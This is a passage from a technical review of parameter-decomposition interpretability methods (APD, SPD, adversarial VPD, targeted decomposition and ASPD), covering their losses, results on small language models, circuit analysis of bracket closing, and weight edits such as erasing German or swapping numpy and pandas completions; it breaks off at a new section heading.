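Some of these goals are easy to satisfy at the expense of the others. The whole network, treated as a single component, is faithful and minimal but not simple. Treating each neuron as a component is also faithful, and the components are simple, but most inputs need a great many of them. Together, the goals express the principle of minimum description length, that the best description of some data is the shortest one. Faithfulness in interpretability research usually means reproducing a network's behaviour, but the standard here is stricter, since different weights can produce the same behaviour.

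### From APD to SPD

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. APD trains a fixed number of components, each as large as the network, using three losses. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components. For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on each input, then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. The simplicity loss favours low-rank components by summing the singular values of each active component's matrices, each raised to a power $p$ below one. With $p = 0.5$, a matrix with singular values of 1 and 1 adds 2 to the loss, while a rank-one matrix with the same Frobenius norm, whose single nonzero singular value is 1.41, adds only 1.19.

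Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. APD recovered the right mechanisms in all three, with small errors.

The method requires too many numbers to be practical for much larger models. Splitting a small language model with 28 million weights outside its embedding into 10,000 components would take about 280 billion numbers, because each component is as large as the full set of weights being split. Gradients also give only a rough estimate of the effect of removing a component, and the researcher must choose the number of components in advance.

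Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, addressed these problems. It replaces full-sized components with rank-one pieces of single matrices. A second network, trained alongside them, predicts which pieces the model needs on each input. SPD tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces and checking whether the output stays the same. Several of the researchers behind APD and SPD now work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

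SPD was mostly a method for toy models. Other researchers had applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small, but nobody had used it on a whole language model or measured how well its results held up under the worst possible removals. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD; Bushnaq et al., April 2026) does both. It keeps most of SPD but adds a search for removals that break the decomposition and a penalty on pieces that the model uses too often.

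### Subcomponents and the remainder

VPD writes each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each term $u_cv_c^{\top}$ is a subcomponent, with a read direction $v_c$ and a write direction $u_c$. The singular value decomposition has the same form, but its directions must be perpendicular, so it can't produce more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. VPD can, which matters because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, along directions that are only roughly perpendicular. In the main experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues used 3,584 subcomponents for the output matrix of each MLP, which has 768 rows and 3,072 columns.

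The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents fail to capture. Including it makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix at every stage of training. But $\Delta$ can have a high rank, so it could hide a lot of computation. VPD therefore treats it as unnecessary on every input, and penalises its size:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\big(\Delta^{l}_{ij}\big)^2,$$

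where $l$ runs over the matrices and $K$ is the total number of weights in them.

A subcomponent belongs to only one matrix, while a mechanism may involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also grouped subcomponents that the model tends to need at the same time. They rarely used these groups, because most subcomponents made sense individually.

### Causal importance and masks

A subcomponent's causal importance, $g$, is a number between 0 and 1 for each token position. It is 0 where removing the subcomponent, fully or partly, doesn't change the model's output, and 1 where it does. Testing this directly would require running the model with every combination of subcomponents, so VPD trains a network, the causal importance function, to predict the values from the model's activations.

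This network has about 540 million weights, by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, while the model it was built for has 67 million. It receives the activations in all layers and at all positions, including later ones. With that much information, it could pass on the right answer through its selection of subcomponents if training only tested the model with the selected ones. Bushnaq and colleagues say that near-perfect scores on such a test would be trivial to achieve.

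VPD prevents this by giving the network control over only part of what happens. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask,

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1,$$

so that the matrix becomes $\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^{\top}$, plus a masked version of $\Delta$. The causal importance function sets $g_c$, but something else chooses $r_c$. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ stays fully on. With $g_c = 0.2$, its mask can be anywhere between 0.2 and 1, and with $g_c = 0$ it can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The model has to give the same output in all these cases.

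### Random and adversarial ablation

Removing part of a network to see what changes is called ablation. VPD chooses the values of $r$ in two ways. Let $P$ be the original model's next-token probabilities and $P_r$ those of the model with masks set by $r$. The corresponding losses, averaged over a batch of text, are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_r)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \max_{r}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_r).$$

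For the random loss, VPD draws each $r_c$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1. SPD relied on this loss, but random values rarely come close to the worst case. On average, they leave each unneeded subcomponent half on, and with thousands of subcomponents the errors tend to cancel out. For the adversarial loss, VPD uses gradient ascent to search for harmful values, repeatedly adjusting $r$ to increase the divergence. A full search at every training step would take too much compute, so VPD takes three small ascent steps each time, starting from the values it reached at the previous training step. In a control run without the adversarial loss, the decomposed model predicted text much worse when the unneeded subcomponents were almost completely absent.

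The two remaining losses limit how many subcomponents the model needs. The first is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}|g_{n,c}|^{p},$$

where $n$ runs over the $N$ token positions in a batch and $c$ over all subcomponents in all matrices. During training, $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4. At $p = 2$, an importance of 0.5 costs 0.25, but at $p = 0.4$ it costs 0.76, so the loss comes to resemble a count of all the subcomponents with any importance.

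This loss doesn't stop one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. A rank-one matrix can do this by using positive inner products with its read direction for one job and negative ones for the other, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of it in some decompositions. They therefore added a loss that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} s_c\log_2(1 + s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_{n=1}^{N}|g_{n,c}|^{p}.$$

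If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 at 50 of 100 positions, its frequency loss is 2.84. Splitting it into two subcomponents with 25 positions each lowers the total frequency loss to 2.35 but leaves $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ at 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm mainly because it worked, but they also argue that a frequently used subcomponent must be specified more precisely to keep the total error low.

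The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + 10^{7}\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

The weight on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ is one of the hardest settings to choose. If it is too high, the decomposition stops reproducing the model, and if it is too low, the model needs too many subcomponents at once.

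### Why every combination must be removable

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to show that a decomposition can be uninformative even if removing all the unneeded components together leaves the output unchanged. For every text $x$ in the training data, they define a component $\theta_x$ that makes the network give the right output on $x$, and mark it as needed only on $x$. They then add one more component that makes the sum equal the original weights, and mark it as never needed. This decomposition is faithful, needs only one component per input, and reproduces every output perfectly. But it is just a lookup table that one can build from the network's outputs without knowing how the network works, and it gives no information about new texts.

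The lookup table fails when some of the unneeded components remain, as a smaller example shows. Suppose a layer copies its two-dimensional input, so that $W$ is the identity matrix, and the data contain only the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. A lookup table would assign a subcomponent $xx^{\top}$ to each input $x$ and mark only that one as needed. Each input has length one, so its subcomponent returns it exactly. But if the subcomponent for $(1,0)$ stayed on for the input $(0.6,0.8)$, it would add $(0.6,0)$, and the output would be $(1.2,0.8)$ instead of $(0.6,0.8)$. A better decomposition has one subcomponent for each coordinate and marks both as needed on the third input.

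The stricter test also detects subcomponents that cancel each other out. If one raises a token's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3. VPD counts both as important.

The main benefit is that explanations of single inputs can be combined. Let $S_1$ be the set of components needed on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set needed on input $x_2$. If any combination of unneeded components can be removed, then a network that keeps all of $S_1$ and $S_2$ gives nearly the original output on both inputs, because the additional components don't interfere. Researchers could then start with a few prompts and extend their explanation to a whole topic, and eventually to the whole model.

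### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not its embedding and unembedding matrices. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were in use at the end, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. On average, the model needed 205 subcomponents at each token position, or 2.1% of those in use. Singular value decompositions of the same matrices would give up to 18,432 pieces and would not show which ones the model needs for a given token.

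They then measured how well the model predicted text with different masks, always leaving out the remainder. The last column shows what percentage of its total training computation the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9 |
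| Only subcomponents with $g > 0$, fully on | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Causal importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4 |
| Only subcomponents with $g > 0.5$, fully on | 3.02 | 8.0 |

The loss rises only from 2.71 to 2.94 when the model keeps just the subcomponents marked as needed, but the original model had already reached that higher loss after 11.8% of its training. The subcomponents marked as unneeded therefore still contribute a fair amount together. Earlier researchers reported a corresponding figure of 10% for GPT-4 when they replaced one layer's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million latents. VPD recovers a similar share after decomposing every layer, but the two models differ enormously in size, and the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained.

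Results were worse in the adversarial test, which searched for harmful masks. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The worst masks therefore make the model confidently wrong, even though they only weaken subcomponents it supposedly doesn't need.

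Many subcomponents are easy to describe. One in the second attention layer responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to words for positions in time. To measure interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick the odd one out from several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't. After they discarded causal importances below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders with standard training. Heap and colleagues' random networks also had good interpretability scores, so the ablation results are better evidence than these scores.

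Some subcomponents can be active without being important. One query subcomponent responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is". The keys that match this query respond to those words, so the subcomponent has little effect on attention when none of them is present. A researcher who looked only at its activity would conclude that it detects verbs and miss most of its function.

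### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the closest alternative for MLPs. Cross-layer transcoders also imitate a layer's effect on later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with each kind of transcoder. When the transcoders were trained in the standard way, to reproduce each layer's activations, VPD had a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This held whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or the total number of weights in the active parts.

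This comparison favours VPD because VPD trains directly on the model's final predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained other transcoders on these predictions too. They had to choose whether each transcoder should receive the original model's activations or those of the modified model, which contain errors from the transcoders that replaced earlier MLPs. The table shows how much each method increased the loss. The transcoder figures are for per-layer transcoders, and cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

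| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on modified activations | as low as 0.32 | about 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | about 0.13 to 0.19 | about 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD was no longer the best method in every setting, but it was the only one whose performance hardly depended on the test. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying what each MLP does. VPD is less able to do this because each version of the model it uses is the original network with some weights weakened.

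Two differences in the set-up may also have helped VPD. Its causal importance function receives the original model's activations from every layer, which gives it more information than a transcoder has. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, counting repeats, while each transcoder was trained on 500 million.

VPD also seems less likely to split one feature into many narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count. Transcoders of every size used nearly all their latents. In a related test, 57.0% of the latents in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents in the equivalent VPD runs. This test is less convincing because subcomponents from different VPD runs are not very similar,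 so few can have several matches.

The low similarity between runs is a problem in itself. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition from different random starting points and compared each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, up from 0.13 before training. With standard training, per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 and cross-layer transcoders reached 0.61, but transcoders trained on final predictions scored slightly lower than VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a subcomponent can be a useful description of some of the model's weights without being the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose reached a similar conclusion about autoencoder features.

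### How the model closes a bracket

An advantage of VPD is that it treats attention matrices like any others. Most attention behaviours in this model involved several heads at once. For example, several heads in layer 1 (the second of four) attend to the previous token or to other recent ones. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent produce most of this behaviour, and they are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had shown this behaviour.

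These subcomponents also help the model close brackets. After the text `< u , v`, the model gives the token `>` a probability of 0.547. This requires information at the position of `v` about the angle bracket that opened three tokens earlier. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new causal importances for this prompt, requiring the model to predict the correct next token under both random and adversarial masks. This left 158 subcomponents.

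The researchers then estimated how strongly each subcomponent $c'$ directly affects a later one, $c$:

$$\mathrm{attr}(c' \to c) = \frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\; a_{c'}\; g_{c'}.$$

Here $a_c$ is the inner product of the subcomponent's read direction with its input, and the derivative leaves out effects that pass through other subcomponents. These estimates form the edges of an attribution graph whose nodes are the subcomponents.

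According to the graph, information about the bracket first reaches `v` through layer 1's attention. The query there is the general one for recent tokens. One of the keys at `<` is the matching general key, and another responds to punctuation and other text boundaries. Of the eight value subcomponents that read information at `<`, three respond mainly to angle brackets, and others respond to brackets or separators more broadly.

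In layer 2, the two query subcomponents at `v` receive part of their input from layer 1's output and match keys that respond to opening brackets and quotation marks. The two layers therefore work partly in sequence, with layer 2 using layer 1's signal that something is open to look for what needs closing. Nine value subcomponents at `<` then provide more detail about the type of bracket. Finally, one MLP subcomponent in layer 2 and one in layer 3 write most strongly towards the token `>`.

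Attributions are only estimates, so Bushnaq and colleagues also removed subcomponents from the original model and measured the effect.

| Removed from the original model | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Layer 1 attention outputs at `v` | 0.015 |
| Layer 2 attention outputs at `v` | 0.020 |
| Layer 3 attention outputs at `v`, except one | 0.498 |
| Either of the two MLP subcomponents | 0.158 or 0.243 |
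| Both MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |

The removals in layer 2 and the MLPs give the clearest evidence, because the model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer distinguished between the kinds. Removing the layer 2 outputs, for example, raised the probability of `)` from 0.079 to 0.279. The removal in layer 1 is harder to interpret. The most likely next token became the end-of-document marker, with a probability of only 0.056, which could mean that the removal disrupted the model's predictions more generally. The exception in layer 3 is a subcomponent that seems to set the usual size of later activations, and removing it ruins the prediction for reasons unrelated to brackets.

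### Small circuits can be misleading

When Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the bracket circuit without random or adversarial masks, they found only 14 subcomponents. These still predicted `>` with everything else removed, but they failed completely under adversarial masks.

The prompt "The princess lost" shows the problem more clearly. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Six subcomponents are enough to reproduce this prediction. Some carry the information that a princess is female from one position to the next, and the others respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. However, the six together give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the model's own, partly because they leave out the parts of the model that favour other words. Under adversarial masks, the probability falls below 0.0005. A larger circuit of 150 subcomponents keeps it at 0.443, which is much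 better but still not a full account.

Many other methods for finding circuits also keep a small set of parts, remove everything else and check the output. Bushnaq and colleagues say in their announcement of the work that their results cast some doubt on circuits found this way. A set of parts can be enough to produce an answer and still omit most of what the model does to reach it. This is a practical problem for anyone editing a model, because the omitted parts remain in the weights and will respond to the edit.

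### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph shows which subcomponents affect which others on one prompt, but not how they combine. Suppose that two subcomponents with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ both feed into a third, and that $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ on the prompt in question. If every causal importance is 1, very different rules can look the same:

| Rule for the third activation | Attributions | Value now | Value without $x_1$ |
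|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$ | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rules have the same attributions, but the second requires both inputs. In the third rule, either input is enough, yet both attributions are zero because the output has reached its maximum and small changes no longer affect it. Attention can have the same problem when a head places nearly all its weight on one token. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* therefore calls the graph a rough approximation. Computing the model's output from the graph also requires running the model.

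A full explanation would state the rule at every step. This should be fairly easy for the matrices that read from the residual stream, since their inputs are almost exact sums of what earlier subcomponents wrote. It is harder for the MLP neurons and attention heads, where many subcomponents can interact nonlinearly. Bushnaq and colleagues expect most unrelated subcomponents to interact little, because otherwise they would interfere with each other. A first measurement was compatible with this, as the strong interactions were mostly within groups of related subcomponents, or between all subcomponents and a few that are nearly always active. But the measurement covered only how often two subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons on the same tokens, not whether this changes the model's output.

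VPD separates mechanisms by finding inputs on which the model needs one but not the other. It would therefore also struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token, according to a comment posted with the online announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues. So the general previous-token subcomponents could contain more than one mechanism.

### How much robustness is enough

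The rise in KL divergence from 0.83 to 40.2 would refute the decomposition if every possible combination of unneeded parts had to be removable, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this standard is too strict. When a network stores many circuits in few dimensions, the circuits it isn't using cause slight interference. For example, half of 100 idle circuits might each add 0.01 to some score while the other half each subtract 0.01. Their total effect is zero when all are on or all are off. If each has an even chance of being removed, the total is typically about 0.05 in either direction. But an adversary who removes only the negative ones raises it to 0.5. A decomposition that correctly treats these circuits as idle would therefore fail the strict standard.

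The evaluation makes such fine-tuning harder by using the same adversarial setting $r_c$ for a subcomponent across a whole batch of 128 texts. A setting that exploits accidental interference in one text should do little harm in the others. This makes the poor results after 160 and 320 steps more worrying, because they are hard to attribute to noise in individual texts. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable and describe their search method as fairly primitive. A better search could also expose more failures in the current decomposition.

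They don't know in general how robust a decomposition needs to be, and suggest deciding by its intended use. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter only for biology. This combination is unlikely to be one of the rare failures that an optimiser finds after hundreds of steps, and the edit may still be acceptable if it affects the model's behaviour on a few unrelated texts. Such failures are harder to accept when the larger goal is to combine many small explanations into an account of the whole model, because nobody knows how many of the necessary combinations fail.

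## Editing through decomposed weights

A decomposition could make weight edits more precise because it gives researchers small parts to change and shows when the model needs each part. Testing this requires comparing these edits with simpler ones, such as a LoRA trained on examples of the desired behaviour. Researchers have run editing experiments with VPD, two newer decomposition methods, and a method that sorts weight directions by curvature. None targeted a harmful behaviour such as deception. The closest was an attempt to stop models from reciting their training data, which can infringe copyright or expose private information.

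### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to edit their 67-million-parameter model to turn every emoticon into a surprised face, by making it predict the token "o" after an opening `:`, `;` or `=`. These characters have many other uses, so the edit had to apply only when they begin an emoticon, and only the model's activations contain that information.

In the MLP output matrix of layer 2, the third of the model's four layers, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first characters of emoticons and hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere. They picked one of the six, kept its read direction $v$, and replaced its write direction $u$ with the direction of "o" in the unembedding matrix:

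$$W' = W - \left(u + \alpha\,\frac{w_o}{\lVert w_o\rVert}\right)v^{\top}.$$

Here $w_o$ is the unembedding vector for "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Subtracting $uv^{\top}$ removes the old subcomponent, and the other term adds a new one that writes along $-w_o$. The minus sign is needed because the subcomponent's inner product with its input is negative when it responds to an emoticon. If the inner product is $-2$ and $\alpha$ is 3, the new subcomponent adds a vector of length 6 in the direction of $w_o$, which raises the score of "o".

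They measured side effects with the KL divergence between the original and the edited model, both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and across the whole dataset. For comparison, they trained LoRAs on the same matrix to predict "o" in the same places and leave the predictions for the surrounding tokens unchanged. LoRAs trained on 10 examples beat the hand edit on nearby tokens, the setting they were trained for, but not across the dataset. LoRAs trained on 947 examples beat it on both measures.

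The LoRAs also benefited from the decomposition, because Bushnaq and colleagues used the chosen subcomponent to find the training examples. They measured success only on tokens where the subcomponent was active, so emoticons it misses don't count against the edit. The edit also discards the original write direction, so its success shows that the subcomponent reads emoticons selectively, but not that VPD correctly identified what the subcomponent writes.

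Bushnaq and colleagues admit that the example is "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that handle only those. But this was the first editing technique they tried, and they expect that better ones exist. For example, the model's last layer still processes the added vector, so a direction that disturbs that layer less might have fewer side effects. In its summary of the work, Goodfire acknowledges that the method still performs worse than fine-tuning. The hand edit is most useful when labelled examples are scarce, or when someone needs to know what an edit does.

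### Fine-tuning one number

One of VPD's developers later used the same decomposition in a hackathon project to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. This method adds no new directions to the weights. It multiplies existing subcomponents by trainable numbers, so that for one subcomponent

$$W' = W + (m-1)\,uv^{\top}.$$

The model is unchanged at $m=1$ and loses the subcomponent at $m=0$. A negative $m$ makes the subcomponent write in the opposite direction. Training pushed the loss on German text towards 10.83, the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. It also penalised changes to the predictions on English text.

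The first version trained the multipliers of 16 subcomponents. With little German text, it damaged English less than a rank-one LoRA on every matrix did, but the LoRA did better as the amount of text grew. Both usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well. The developer had meant to protect everything except German, but had mistakenly told the AI agent running the experiment to protect only English.

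Most of the 16 subcomponents had labels that described foreign languages in general, and only one had a label that mentioned German alone. Training just that subcomponent's multiplier brought performance on German down to chance with about four German tokens and raised the loss on English by less than 0.1. The LoRAs needed 32 tokens to do the same, although they had about 55,000 trainable parameters at rank one and 221,000 at rank four. The best solution made the multiplier negative. Making it very large also disrupted German but did more damage elsewhere.

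The one-number edit left French and Spanish almost unchanged, even though it wasn't trained to preserve them. It damaged Italian, but a closer look suggested that the subcomponent also responds to Italian text, so its label was incomplete. A rank-one LoRA restricted to the same matrix damaged all three languages. The benefit therefore came from the choice of subcomponent, not just from editing the right matrix.

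The count of four tokens understates the data used, because the decomposition and its labels had already drawn on a lot of German text. The project also didn't include an autoencoder, so it is unclear whether one would have allowed an equally selective intervention. But the labels did help by suggesting why the first version had damaged other languages, and dropping the other 15 subcomponents spared French and Spanish.

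### Decomposing only what the edit needs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and most of the resulting parts are irrelevant to any given edit. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduced a version that finds only the parts a model needs for chosen inputs. The user supplies these target inputs and a broad sample of ordinary text. Each matrix is again a sum of subcomponents and a remainder $\Delta$. VPD keeps the remainder small, but in targeted decomposition it can be any size because it holds everything the model never uses on the target inputs.

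During training, an adversary can weaken $\Delta$ by any amount on target inputs, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output without $\Delta$. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ stays fully on, and training penalises every subcomponent still needed there. Mechanisms that serve only ordinary text therefore end up in $\Delta$.

A small example shows why the ordinary text is necessary. Suppose a layer copies its two-dimensional input, and the only target input is $(1,0)$. Two possible subcomponents are

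$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both give the right output for $(1,0)$, so the target data doesn't favour either. But removing the second changes the layer's output for $(0,1)$ from $(0,1)$ to $(-5,1)$, while removing the first doesn't change it. Training on ordinary text favours the first because the model doesn't need it for other inputs.

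Vigouroux and Sharkey first recovered known mechanisms in toy models, then applied the method to the four-layer model from the VPD work. They targeted code in CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, and obtained 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition, which has 9,972 subcomponents in use. A model made of these 1,638 subcomponents alone had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. On English text it mostly predicted "the". The subcomponents capture much of how the model predicts CSS but not all of it, since a divergence of 0.6 is still considerable.

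Removing the model's ability to write CSS was harder than isolating it, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also used for other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore looked for subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely on anything else. One of these responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. In the examples they show, removing a single such subcomponent made predictions worse on CSS and left predictions on other languages unchanged, which damaged part of the CSS ability without erasing it.

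### Erasing and rewiring two memorised completions

The most precise edits came from a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its embedding. The model had memorised `import numpy as np` and `import pandas as pd`, which is how Python programmers almost always import these libraries. Vigouroux and Sharkey used the two lines, without their last words, as the target prompts and found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered for only one prompt and others for both. Several of the shared ones also mattered for ordinary text, such as those active at the start of every line.

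Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt completely suppressed that prompt's completion. On other text, the edited model's KL divergence from the original stayed below 0.01. Vigouroux and Sharkey also ran a decomposition on the two prompts without ordinary text or a catch-all component. It reproduced the completions, but removing any of its subcomponents had severe side effects. As in the two-dimensional example, a decomposition can reproduce a model's output even when its parts are not safe to remove.

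They then tried to exchange the two completions. If one subcomponent reads that the library is numpy and another reads that it is pandas, the exchange is

$$u_1v_1^{\top} + u_2v_2^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; s_1\,u_2v_1^{\top} + s_2\,u_1v_2^{\top}.$$

The edit swaps the write directions of two subcomponents and leaves their read directions unchanged. The factors $s_1$ and $s_2$ correct for the difference in the subcomponents' activity. For example, if the first subcomponent has an activity of 2 on its prompt and the second has an activity of 4 on its own, $s_1$ is 2 and $s_2$ is 0.5. Vigouroux and Sharkey did this for one pair of subcomponents in an attention value matrix and one pair in an MLP output matrix, both in block 9.

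The edited model completed `import numpy as` with `pd` and `import pandas as` with `np`, including inside ordinary code. On most other tokens the KL divergence stayed below 0.1, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. The swap is a stricter test than the emoticon edit because it works only if the decomposition found the right write directions as well as the right read directions. The decomposition's training did not reward this kind of swap, and these were the only two pairs tested.

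Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that short memorised sequences are an easy target, and that editing knowledge about the world will probably take more work. They compared the erasure with the simpler decomposition but not with LoRA or a fact editor such as ROME, so it is unclear whether such a precise edit needed a decomposition.

The target data also affects what the method finds, because the decomposition can merge two subcomponents that are always active together on the target inputs. In the four-layer model, the two import prompts yielded 77 subcomponents, although the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. Editing one mechanism without changing another therefore requires target inputs on which the two are not always active together.

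A more serious problem for erasing knowledge is that a model may have two mechanisms that can each do the same task alone. The decomposition can then reproduce the output with one and leave the other in $\Delta$, where it survives the edit. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number through two attention layers, randomly switching off one of the layers during training so that each learned the task. The decomposition missed many of the redundant parts. They also looked for subcomponents whose removal barely damages the full model but clearly damages it when $\Delta$ is absent, which suggests a backup in $\Delta$. They found some in the CSS decomposition but none in the one for numpy and pandas. The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, so it can't rule out hidden backups.

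### Tying weight components to activation features

VPD trains its subcomponents on the model's final output, and the learning signal has to pass back through every later layer. This may be one reason why it is hard to apply to large models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, published a method in September 2026 that avoids this. Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD) trains the components of a matrix to reproduce the output of that matrix directly:

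$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^{\top}x)\,u_c.$$

Here $x$ is the input to the matrix, and $g_c$ is 1 if component $c$ is on and 0 if it is off. A sparse autoencoder of the residual stream determines which components are on. ASPD trains the autoencoder and the components together, so each component belongs to one activation feature that people can try to label. Unlike VPD's subcomponents, ASPD's components don't have to add up to the original matrix, and ASPD doesn't train them to be removable in any combination.

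Cao and colleagues tested editing on a single matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They trained a separate autoencoder on the output of each matrix and chose some of its features as targets. They then subtracted the components with the largest estimated effect on those features from the matrix, and measured

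$$\text{localization} = \frac{\text{change in target features}}{\text{change in all features}}.$$

They also divided this score by the score for removing the same number of random components. These are the results for edits aimed at one feature:

| Method | GPT-2 small: localization (ratio to random) | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.040 (3.1) | 0.013 (2.7) | 0.053 (6.7) |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.049 (3.0) | 0.012 (4.3) | 0.050 (2.5) |
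| VPD | 0.017 (0.9) | 0.004 (0.5) | 0.020 (0.9) |

ASPD's edits were clearly more selective than random ones, and VPD's weren't. But even in the best case, about 95% of the change was in features that the edit was not supposed to affect, partly because tiny changes add up across the autoencoders' tens of thousands of features.

The large ratio for ASPD on Qwen also needs careful interpretation, because its localization is almost the same as the transcoder's, at 0.053 compared with 0.050. ASPD's ratio is higher mainly because random edits to its components were less selective, at about 0.008 compared with 0.020. When edits targeted several features at once, ASPD's ratio on Qwen rose to 11.1, but its localization fell to 0.044.

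The test favours methods that start from activations, because an autoencoder defines what counts as a precise edit. It also measures changes only on tokens where the target features are active, and doesn't show whether the edit affects other text or the model's answers. The results also don't show VPD at its best, because its training on Gemma and Qwen had probably failed to find useful components. Those components scored 0.20 and 0.22 on an interpretability test where guessing gives 0.20. Cao and colleagues tried to improve VPD with their local training signal, but it remained well behind ASPD.

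In a result that bears on VPD's main idea, Cao and colleagues found that training the transcoder to withstand random removals of inactive components lowered its ratio for single features from 3.0 to 0.6 on GPT-2 small, from 4.3 to 2.6 on Gemma and from 2.5 to 1.0 on Qwen. They still think robustness to removals could be valuable in principle, and leave combining it with their method to future work.

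In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. They examined how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An attention head in the middle of the network attends to the repeated name, and its output makes later heads less likely to select that name. Removing one query component and one key component substantially reduced this attention. The edit confirms that the two components contribute to a known mechanism, though it targets an attention pattern on a well-studied prompt rather than a behaviour that someone would want to change.

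### Removing rarely used directions

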